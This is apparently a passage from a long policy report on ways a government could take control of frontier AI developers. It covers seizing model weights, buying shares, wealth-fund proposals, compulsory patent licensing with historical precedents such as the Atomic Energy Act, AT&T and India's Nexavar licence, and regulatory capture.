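A government that wanted only the model might try to take the weights but not the company. Patent law does not cover a bare list of numbers, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers numbers that a computer produced in training. Trade-secret law fits best, if the developer keeps the weights secret.

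In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret, so the government could not avoid paying compensation by copying a model's weights and then returning them. Monsanto's claim depended on what the government had promised, so a developer should get a written promise of secrecy before submitting a model for the voluntary federal review.

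The Supreme Court held in 1910, in a dispute over a Boston street, that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. If the Pentagon ran its copy of the model on its own computers and shared it with no one, Anthropic would lose little more than the fees the Pentagon would have paid, but if the government published the weights, Anthropic would lose most of what it could still have earned from the model.

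Even that might be a modest sum. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose its models would have kept earning at that rate for another six months, and that 40% of the revenue remained after the cost of serving customers. Suppose half of that remainder came from the weights and half from the brand, software and customers' habits.

$17 billion × 2 quarters × 40% × 50% = $6.8 billion

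That is about 0.4% of Anthropic's market value in early December. Most of the rest reflects investors' expectations for models that the company has not yet built. A court could instead value the weights at the cost of training an equivalent model, but it would have to decide whether to count the failed runs. Like the owners of the Kimball Laundry, Anthropic could also claim for damage to the rest of its business if customers left for good, and that claim could be much larger than the price of the weights.

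Taking the weights would cost the state much less than buying the developer, but the model would be out of date within months and the state would lack the staff to replace it.

### What a share of a developer would cost

Anthropic has had a public share price since 19 November, so a government could use the British railway method, but it would have to choose a date for the valuation. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, when the company was worth about $1.63 trillion. At the November low, the same shares would have cost about $0.99 trillion.

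The number of shares is also uncertain. A News valued the company at about $1.4 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies nearly 17 billion shares, while CNA's figure implies just over 13 billion. The difference is probably due to options and other rights to future shares, whose holders a buyer of the whole company would also have to pay. Using the larger count, Anthropic would have cost about $2.06 trillion on 3 December.

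OpenAI has no public share price. In early November it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A month later, investors were still reluctant to fill the round, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The table therefore probably overstates the price OpenAI would sell for.

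| Share of the company | Anthropic, at $1.63 trillion | OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $81.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $144 billion |
| 50% | $815 billion | $625 billion | $1.44 trillion |
| 100% | $1.63 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $2.88 trillion |

Buying both would cost roughly 9% of a year's American output. Britain's railway purchase cost about 8% of its output in 1948, so a state that pays in bonds could manage the sum. The running costs would be harder to cover, starting with interest of about $130 billion a year at 4.5%. The British government expected fares to pay the interest on its railway stock, but OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Taxpayers would have to cover both the interest and the cash shortfall until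 the company made a profit.

### Votes and income

A government that buys shares doesn't necessarily get a say in how the company is run. When the U.S. government took a stake in Intel in 2025, it gained a claim on the company's value but agreed to vote with the board on most questions. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, taken the same year, lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but gives it no meaningful share of the profits.

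If a government bought every Anthropic share except the founders' Class F share, it would own all the profits, but the seven founders could still outvote it because their share carries a bare majority of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a further obstacle because it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026).

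The Class F share would also be hard to price. Its expected income is zero, so an earnings-based formula would give it a value of zero, but a buyer who wanted control would pay a great deal for it. Britain avoided this problem in 1948 by transferring the railways' property to a public body and giving the shareholders stock in exchange. Congress could do the same, but a president could not do so through a negotiated shareholding.

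### The proposals in December 2026

None of the proposals for public ownership of frontier developers had taken effect by early December. They differ most in what the public would pay and whether it would get voting rights.

| Proposal | Public share | Votes | Payment to owners | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Yes, through a commission | None | Not law; lapses in January unless he reintroduces it |
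| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading developer | Not settled | None reported | No agreement |
| President Trump's remarks | No figure | Not settled | Not settled | No decision |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan | All of a failed developer | Yes | No windfall for investors | Condition not met |

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, of half the equity of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to its summary, the act covers companies in data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as model developers. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would contribute only about $1.4 trillion of that, so the rest would have to come from the other companies the act covers.

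Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The separated companies could not share directors or lend to each other (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Amazon or Google would find it very hard to make this separation in three months.

The government would then use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Under the bill, the fund would receive shares in exact proportion to a company's existing equity, which works for a company with one class of stock. Anthropic has only one Class F share, which Congress could not easily halve. If the founders kept it, the fund would hold about 25% of the votes, too few to block an ordinary decision.

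The promised payments would also weaken the fund's influence over time. The fund would distribute 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Anthropic and OpenAI don't make profits to distribute, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would shrink to 25% in about fourteen years.

Whether Congress could do this without paying depends on whether a court treats the levy as a tax or a taking. The Supreme Court repeated in 2013 that taxes are not takings, and Sanders labels the levy an excise tax. Opponents would argue that an order to hand over half of a company's shares more closely resembles the raisin growers' case, in which the government had to pay for the crop it took. If they won, the government would owe the value of the shares, about as much as the fund was worth. Opponents could also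 call the levy a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterms, so the bill may get a hearing in 2027, but Trump could still veto it.

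OpenAI proposed a milder version in April 2026, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Existing shareholders would bear the cost, about $62.5 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to the summary of Sanders's bill.

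President Trump has welcomed the idea since June without committing to it. In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he was asked about OpenAI and Anthropic and answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His advisers disagree about who should hold any shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to put them in savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants a sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered plans for such a fund in February 2025, but none exists.

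On 23 November the president told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia, the chipmaker, but did not want to be sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The next day he told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late", as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports. The Intel deal suggests how he might pay for a stake. Of the $8.9 billion the government put in, $5.7 billion was grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. An AI developer with no unpaid grants would have to sell its shares for new money or give them up for some other benefit.

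On Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose moving the research staff of failed AI companies to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress and with pay closer to civil-service rates. Staff who disliked that could leave. The lower pay would save money, but it would worsen the loss of researchers that any takeover risks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has failed. OpenAI looked weaker in early December. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI Is Reportedly 20% Behind Its Revenue Target* (2026).

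A company's failure would lower the price of nationalizing it but would not prevent disputes over compensation. In 1976 the government moved the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railroads into Conrail, a new company, and nearly five years later the government settled Penn Central's claim for about $2.1 billion. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to take the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw the case out because the shareholders had no right to bring that claim themselves.

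### Conflicts of interest, politics and bailouts

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them. He argues that owning shares in one would give it a reason to favour that company. Cato has counted federal stakes in 41 businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and DeHaven complains that the administration acquired them without Congress's approval. The conflict of interest is sharper in frontier AI than in steel. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, ordering the company to withdraw an unsafe model would reduce the value of the government's shares.

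Kalash accepts the objection and proposes safeguards. A ring-fenced fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, would hold small stakes with capped or suspended voting rights. A company that gave the state shares would get no protection from antitrust or liability law in return. These rules would help limit the risk of political control, but the government would still have a financial interest in the companies, because shares without votes lose value just as fast when a regulator acts.

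Supporters can answer that the government already has that interest, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. The tax works much like a large non-voting shareholding, and few people think it stops the government from enforcing safety rules. The comparison is fair for profitable companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay little tax on profits while they lose money, whereas a stake would immediately expose the public to their share prices.

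Critics also worry that politicians would run the companies. British ministers held down the prices of coal and rail travel after nationalization, at the industries' expense. But Trump has influenced companies in which the government owned no shares. He called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before the government got its shares. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House, according to Mint. Refusing to buy shares therefore would not keep politics out of AI companies, though buying voting shares would give politicians formal power in addition to their informal influence.

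Senator Sanders's bill is meant to give the public that formal power so that it can slow AI down, which a passive fund could not do. Critics point out that Norway's wealth fund, which he cites with approval, holds no more than 10% of any listed company. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue that already belonged to the state. Sanders replies that AI was also built from a public resource, people's collective knowledge. That supports some payment to the public, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half.

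The Center Square reports that some critics expect companies to move abroad. Sanders would keep taxing a company that moved its headquarters if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. The rule would not stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

A public shareholding could also make bailouts more likely, since a government would be embarrassed to let its own investment fail. Sanders would forbid the fund to spend money rescuing AI companies, and he says that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value. The Treasury would lose no purchase money because it would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would bear half of the shareholders' losses, and the yearly payments would shrink. In past rescues, the Treasury lost about $11 billion on General Motors after 2009, while the government gained about $23 billion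 on AIG. Kalash would have the state agree its terms before any crisis, including the right to buy shares at a set price and a duty to keep public services running if the developer became insolvent.

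## Patents under compulsory licence

A government that only wants to use an invention does not have to buy the company that owns it. A patent lets an inventor stop everyone else from making, using or selling the invention for a limited number of years. Under a compulsory licence, the inventor can no longer stop the licensee, who pays a fee called a reasonable royalty in return.

### Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act

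To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to copy it. A patent on a better way to make plutonium would therefore have helped other countries build a bomb. Permanently secret patents might have avoided this, but James Newman and Byron Miller call the idea absurd in *Patents and Atomic Energy* (1947) because it would cause confusion whenever such a patent came before a court. Both lawyers had helped to draft the Act, so their article is partly a defence of it.

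In section 11 of the 1946 Act, the U.S. Congress instead set different rules for different uses.

| Use of the invention | Patent rights after 1946 | Payment to the owner or inventor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons | None | Just compensation for an existing patent; a possible award for a new invention |
| For those purposes and others | Only over the other uses | The same |
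| Nuclear research | None over use in research | Just compensation for an existing patent; nothing for a later one |
| Other uses of atomic energy, such as power | Full, until the Commission declared a public interest | A reasonable royalty after the declaration |

Newman and Miller thought inventors of weapons and production equipment lost little in practice, because only the government could lawfully buy what they had invented. Companies with existing products had more to lose. For example, uranium plants needed high-vacuum pumps, which other industries also used. A pump maker kept its patent rights in the ordinary market, but the Atomic Energy Commission could now license a competitor to make the same pump for the government's plants. Newman and Miller expected the Commission to keep buying from the patent owner in most cases, since working out compensation would be a nuisance.

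The research rule let a laboratory build its own copy of a patented cyclotron, a particle accelerator, without asking or paying the patent owner. Other companies still could not make copies and sell them to laboratories. The rule also covered development, so an industrial laboratory could build a whole experimental power plant without regard to anyone's patents.

Patents on ordinary uses stayed in force until the Commission declared one "affected with the public interest", an idea the Supreme Court had applied to Chicago's grain elevators. The Commission had to make this declaration if the invention used atomic energy or was essential to using it, and if the Act's aims required other firms to have it. The declaration automatically licensed the invention to the Commission and to every company that held a section 7 licence to use atomic energy. A court could order such a company to pay the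 patent owner, but not to stop using the invention. Newman and Miller point out that without this rule, the owner of a patent on one essential part could have blocked a reactor that the Commission had already approved.

Congress exempted medical treatment from section 7 licences to give doctors as much freedom as possible, but only holders of those licences could use a patent after a declaration. A company that needed someone else's patent to make a cancer treatment device therefore had no right to a compulsory licence, and the patent owner could charge whatever patients or hospitals would pay. Newman and Miller blame a drafting mistake for this gap. The Commission could still condemn a medical patent and pay for it, but that was a much blunter remedy.

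Opponents treated section 11 as an attack on private property. A former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that Congress had copied it from the Soviet constitution, although Britain had allowed compulsory licences since 1883.

### The Patent Compensation Board

Owners who wanted payment applied to a Patent Compensation Board of two or more Commission employees. The Board had to consider three things in setting a royalty, and could consider a fourth:

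1. any defence that a company accused of infringing the patent could have raised in court, such as that the patent was invalid;
2. how far federal money had paid for the research;
3. how useful, new and important the invention was;
4. optionally, what the owner had spent on developing or buying it.

For patents the government had revoked or taken, the Board also considered how much anyone had actually used the invention. An owner who disagreed could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

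Newman and Miller defend the second point by arguing that a manufacturer should earn a profit on the equipment it makes, but that a royalty on top rewards the inventor for taking a risk, and in a federal project the public had taken the risk. Congress gave the Board no formula for reducing royalties, but if a patent would normally earn $500,000 and federal money had paid for four-fifths of the research, a proportional cut would leave the owner $100,000. Newman and Miller would have paid no royalty on an invention from a wholly federal project.

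Congress made development cost an optional factor in setting royalties because an inventor might have spent far more than the result was worth. A royalty high enough to recover all the spending on an essential device could also have kept small manufacturers out.

The Board's members worked for the agency that had to pay. At a 1964 hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer suggested that the Board wore inventors down until they accepted small sums. Roland Anderson, a patent lawyer for the Commission, denied it and said that applicants often caused the delays. *Incentives & Awards*, a review from about 1976 by the government's energy research agency, counts 38 cases and 29 decisions in thirty years. The median case took three years and four months, and one took 18 years. The government settled four large claims, over technology behind billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium,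 for less than $1 million in total.

Congress kept compulsory licensing in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, limited to patents of "primary importance", and renewed it every five years until the 1970s. By 1964 the Commission had never used it. By then the government owned about 3,300 atomic energy patents, mostly because it had paid for the research, and had issued more than a thousand free licences, most to small firms. Anderson knew of no private owner who had refused a licence. The Commission argued that the unused power discouraged refusals. That may be true, but private owners held so few important patents that they had little chance to refuse.

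### Enrico Fermi's claim

One of the important private patents came from work in Rome, where Enrico Fermi and his colleagues discovered in 1934 that neutrons, the particles that can split uranium atoms, cause more nuclear reactions after paraffin wax slows them down. The reactors that made plutonium for the bomb relied on slow neutrons. Seven inventors received an American patent on the method in 1940, and *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes their attempt to get paid for it.

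In October 1948 the inventors' agent asked the Board for $1.9 million, made up of $1 million for the rights they had lost and $100,000 for each of the nine years left on the patent. Unofficially they would have taken $900,000, a figure that the head of the wartime research office had accepted in 1945. Federal funding could not reduce the award, since the US government had not paid for the work in Rome. The Commission's lawyer, Bennett Boskey, instead denied that the method was essential to making bomb material, and noted that some of the inventors were still Italian citizens, whose rights the peace treaty with Italy had limited. He also objected that Fermi's seat on the Commission's advisory committee was a conflict of interest, and the Justice Department agreed.

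In August 1950 the agent sued for $10 million to try to force a settlement, against Fermi's advice. Within weeks one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union. The others, anxious to avoid publicity, dropped the suit. In 1953 they accepted $300,000, or about $28,000 each after tax. The payment covered both the loss of patent rights and the government's past use of the method, according to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953). Pontecorvo's share stayed in a bank account.

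The inventors thus received 16% of their formal claim. Politics explains some of the gap, but secrecy would have weakened any applicant's case. Boskey himself wrote that an applicant worked largely "in the dark", because only the government knew how it had used the invention. An AI developer that claimed payment for classified military use of its technology would have the same problem.

### Government use of any patent

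The Commission didn't need section 11 for its own work. A law that Congress passed in 1910 and extended to contractors in 1918, now section 1498 of Title 28, lets the federal government use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and without first negotiating or declaring an emergency. The owner cannot stop the use and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

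Officials have also used the law as a threat. After someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said the government might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro. Bayer kept its patent and its sales, but cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

Section 1498 also covers copyright, which protects much of a developer's software. The Pentagon could therefore run a program it already had without the owner's consent, as long as it paid. But the law only permits use, so the government cannot invoke it to make a company hand over something it has kept secret.

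### The aircraft patent pool

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another on common terms. As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the main American patents on aircraft and had fought over them in court for years. Wright-Martin wanted a 5% royalty on each aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million for the government to buy or condemn the basic patents.

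The manufacturers agreed to a patent pool that July. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each receive no more than $2 million. Members also had to license their future aircraft patents to one another, usually for free, although arbitrators could award a fee for an exceptional patent.

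Ron Katznelson and John Howells (2015) found little evidence that patents had prevented anyone from building aircraft, contrary to the usual account that lawsuits had crippled American production and the pool rescued it. They argue that the government, as almost the only buyer, used the pool to push the royalty down. On either account, the threat of condemnation gave Wright-Martin and Curtiss a good reason to sign. The Justice Department sued in 1972 to dissolve the pool, partly because companies that had to share their inventions had less reason to compete in research, and the pool ended in 1975.

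### India's licence for Nexavar

Most countries' compulsory licences must comply with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under Article 31, the applicant must usually have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms first, although a government may waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive and mainly for the domestic market. The patent owner must get "adequate remuneration" that takes account of the licence's economic value, and must be able to have the decision reviewed.

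India granted its first such licence in March 2012, for Nexavar, Bayer's drug for liver and kidney cancer. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and the patent office found that the drug reached little more than 2% of the patients who needed it. Natco, an Indian manufacturer, offered to sell it for 8,880 rupees a month. The office gave Natco a licence for the rest of the patent's life at a royalty of 6% of sales, which an appeal board raised to 7% in 2013.

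At 7%, Bayer received about 620 rupees for each month's treatment that Natco sold, roughly 0.2% of the 280,000 rupees Bayer charged. The value of a royalty therefore depends heavily on which price it is a percentage of. Bayer lost less than this comparison suggests, because few of Natco's customers could have paid Bayer's price. Natco had already worked out how to make the drug and needed only permission.

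### Effects on invention

Two studies of large-scale compulsory licensing found that invention increased afterwards, although the standard objection is that companies will invent less if others can use the results. Both studies have limits that matter for AI.

During the First World War the American government seized German-owned patents. It sold about 4,700 of them, mostly in chemistry, to the new Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) divided chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields. The Foundation had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of them. Moser and Voena used nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939 to compare American inventors' patenting in these fields and the others, before and after the licensing. Americans patented about 20% more in the licensed fields than the trend in the other fields would have predicted.

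This comparison rules out causes that affected all of chemistry equally, such as the wartime loss of German imports, but not the possibility that licensees chose fields in which Americans were about to advance anyway. Patent counts also don't measure how valuable the inventions were. The people who gained from licensing were not those who lost their rights. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser (2017) studied the latter group and found about 28% more invention in Germany in fields where licensing had occurred, possibly because competition pushed German firms to work harder. But the seizure was a single wartime event, so it provides little evidence about how companies behave when they expect to lose control of every future invention.

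The second study concerns AT&T, which in January 1956 settled an antitrust suit in which the government had tried to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents free of charge and future ones for a reasonable royalty. It also had to stay out of almost every business except regulated telecommunications.

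Martin Watzinger and three colleagues (2020) measured how much other companies built on AT&T's inventions by counting how often their later patents cited AT&T's. They compared these counts with citations to patents of the same age and technical field that had been cited about as often before the settlement. Citations to AT&T's patents rose relative to the comparison patents, by about 17% in the first five years according to an earlier version of the paper, and young, small companies accounted for much of the rise. The whole increase came from outside telecommunications, with no measurable effect inside the industry, where AT&T still controlled the market for equipment.

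The study can't fully separate the effect of the free licences from that of the ban on entering other businesses, because the ban also assured newcomers that AT&T would not compete with them. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a secure income from telephone calls, so it could give away its patents and still pay for research. A frontier developer has no such income and depends on keeping ahead of its competitors.

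### Why a patent licence would transfer little

Patents matter much less in AI than in drugs or chemicals. Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017 and received an American patent on it in 2019. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others built on the design without a public fight over patents, so a compulsory licence would give them permission for something they already do.

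Leading AI developers keep most of their valuable knowledge secret, including how they select data, which training methods failed and how they adjust a finished model. The law already lets competitors use a secret method they discover independently, so permission alone would not help them. To give them access, a government would have to force developers to disclose their secrets. Unlike a patent licence, that disclosure could not be cancelled later, because competitors would keep what they had learned.

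The Senate's 1970 version of the Clean Air Act would have made companies license trade secrets and know-how, as well as patents, if other firms needed them to meet pollution limits. Senators narrowed the rule to know-how in commercial use after an objection that it would be unworkable for industry to disclose everything it knew. The final law covered only patents. It applied only when a court found, at the attorney general's request, that other firms could not comply without the patent and that competition might suffer.

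Earlier licensees could not learn enough from patents alone. DuPont recruited German chemists in the early 1920s because it could not make good dyes from the patents. In 1952, AT&T offered a nine-day course to companies that had paid for a transistor licence, and its 1956 settlement required it to supply technical information for a fee.

### What forced access to AI would cover

An order to share a frontier model could cover three things, with very different effects.

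- **Weights.** A competitor could run the model at once and adapt it. This would transfer the most, but every additional copy is another chance for thieves, and a licensee could remove the safeguards. Letting licensees use and adapt the model on the developer's own servers would reduce both risks, though they would then depend on the developer to keep it running.
- **Technical know-how.** This would help a competitor build its next model as well as copy the present one. The order would have to specify documents, code and staff time, and an unwilling developer could comply with the words while giving little help.
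- **Outputs used for training.** Developers' terms commonly forbid distillation, the practice at issue between OpenAI and xAI. A law could make that clause unenforceable without requiring anyone to hand over anything.

A model's outputs are cheap compared with what a competitor can learn from them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the answers would have cost about $320,000 at OpenAI's December list price for GPT-6.2 Sol output. A developer that had to allow distillation would probably raise its prices, hide more of the model's reasoning or turn away suspected competitors, so the rule would also need a duty to serve.

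A royalty on the weights would also be hard to set. Under the 1946 standards, federal funding would reduce it very little, since private investors pay for nearly all frontier training. A percentage of sales, as India used, could fall far short of the cost of developing the weights. If licensees had matched Anthropic's sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a 6% royalty would have earned Anthropic about $1 billion, a sixth of what Tom's Hardware estimates the company spent on computing for research, training and internal use in those months. The royalty could be higher, but then only large companies could afford it.

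Because models go out of date in months, the order would be nearly worthless unless it covered future models, and the two studies offer the least guidance on that case. Developers might still invest if they could keep each model to themselves for a year before sharing it, but competitors would then receive a model that was already out of date.

Companies do sell this kind of access voluntarily. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that Microsoft, its largest outside investor, would have rights to its models and products until 2032. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end by 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most valuable work. The two companies treated methods as more sensitive than models. Microsoft had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so these terms give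 a court little help in valuing a licence for a company that has invested nothing.

### Demands for access

Few people have asked for a compulsory licence to a frontier model, and the closest demands have had other legal grounds. In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped to fund OpenAI as a non-profit, asked a California court to make it open its research and technology to the public. He argued that its founders had broken an agreement to do this, so his claim would not have applied to other developers. He withdrew the suit that June and later brought a different one.

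In 2024 an American federal court found that Google had broken antitrust law by maintaining a monopoly in online search. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index, and some data on how people use its search engine, with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Google appealed. The order does not cover Google's AI models. It also depends on a finding of illegal conduct, and no court has made such a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models. The interoperability that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would let customers switch between models without giving competitors the models themselves.

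In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would benefit AI developers instead of binding them. Developers would be able to train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and authors could not refuse but would share a royalty. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, objected because it wanted developers to be able to train without paying. A developer that accepted such a licence over other people's books would find it harder to argue that a compulsory licence over its own model was wrong in principle. It could still reply that the books were already published, whereas its weights are valuable largely because they are secret.

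## The bodies that took control and the checks on them

A compulsory licence moves some control from one company to its competitors, but most of the other instruments move it to public officials, who have interests of their own. How well the public fared therefore depended a good deal on who could dismiss those officials and who could see what they were doing.

### The fight over the atomic commission

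By the autumn of 1945 most politicians in Washington agreed that the government should own the atomic industry, but they disagreed about who should run it. Lawyers for the War Department wrote the first bill, which Senator Edwin Johnson and Representative Andrew May introduced on 3 October. Under the May–Johnson bill, a part-time commission of nine would choose an administrator to manage the day-to-day work. Serving military officers could hold any of these posts, and the president would have only limited power to remove commissioners. May's committee at first held only one day of hearings on the bill.

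Many Manhattan Project scientists had spent years under the Army's security rules and feared the bill would extend them into peacetime. They formed associations and lobbied against it in Washington. Truman's staff objected that a part-time commission whose members the president could hardly remove would answer to nobody. Truman withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December that provided for five full-time commissioners serving at the pleasure of the president. So for McMahon's side, civilian control meant control by an elected president as well as the exclusion of military officers.

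In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped the Army's supporters. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military committee with a broad right to review the Commission's work, but settled for a narrower right after thousands of letters of protest. The House voted to reserve a seat on the Commission for an officer, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the provision. The final Act contained four checks.

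- **The commissioners** worked full time and could hold no other job. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection missing from McMahon's first draft.
- **A General Advisory Committee** of nine civilians, whom the president appointed, advised on scientific and technical questions.
- **A Military Liaison Committee** had a right to consultation on weapons. If it objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the president.
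- **A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy**, with nine senators and nine representatives, had to be kept "fully and currently informed" by the Commission.

The debate over the hydrogen bomb tested these arrangements. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the General Advisory Committee advised against an urgent programme to build it, and three of the five commissioners agreed. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, and military leaders pressed for the programme, and Truman approved it in January 1950. The checks made sure that the president heard the objections, but voters heard very little, and much of what they did hear came from Senator Johnson's accidental mention of the project on television.

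The Commission could also punish dissent. In 1954 it withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the committee's former chairman, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He could no longer see the information he would have needed to argue with the government, though he lost no property.

### Promoter and regulator

Congress told the Commission in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power and also to license it for safety. The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental design, about thirty miles from Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers said there was not enough evidence that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advice confidential. Trade unions sued to stop construction, but the Supreme Court ruled for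 the Commission in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The Commission also withheld bad news about ordinary reactors. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated the 1957 accident study to consider larger plants, and the worst-case estimate rose from about 3,400 deaths to as many as 45,000. The Commission did not publish the result until 1973. The Joint Committee might have forced it to publish sooner, but the committee's members were among nuclear power's strongest advocates in Congress.

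In 1974 Congress split the Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. The separation helped, though the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 still found traces of the old promotional attitude among the regulators. A government that owned a frontier developer and also judged whether its models were safe would recreate the arrangement that Congress abandoned.

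### When regulators side with the industry

The Interstate Commerce Commission had no duty to promote the railroads it regulated, yet it came to defend them. It began with the support of farmers and small shippers, and later of reforming presidents. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that as these allies lost interest, the Commission came to rely on the railroads for political support. The railroads praised the Commission, opposed plans to reduce its independence, and backed the 1935 law that gave it control over their new competitors, the truckers. Huntington concluded that the Commission had lost its claim to independence.

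This condition is now called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler offered a general explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something an industry seeks for its own benefit, mainly because officials can keep out new competitors. A rule that costs each customer a dollar a year may be worth millions to each company, so only the companies have a reason to lobby. His evidence included state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser in states with many farm trucks, and in states where railroads carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker.

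Critics accept that companies lobby but doubt that they always win. Richard Posner pointed out in 1974 that regulators often make companies serve some customers at a loss, a requirement no industry would seek for itself. In 1980 Congress opened trucking to competition over the objections of trucking companies and their union. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars diagnose capture too readily, often without showing what the public interest required. They also think capture is usually partial and preventable.

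The railroad case does not fit Stigler's theory perfectly. When the Southern Railway tried in 1961 to cut its grain rates by more than half, using larger cars, the Interstate Commerce Commission obstructed the cut for about four years to protect barges and trucks. By then the Commission was protecting every established carrier, including some against competition from the railroads. For AI, the more immediate danger may be an agency that protects all the developers it has already approved, without favouring any one of them.

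### Licences and the press

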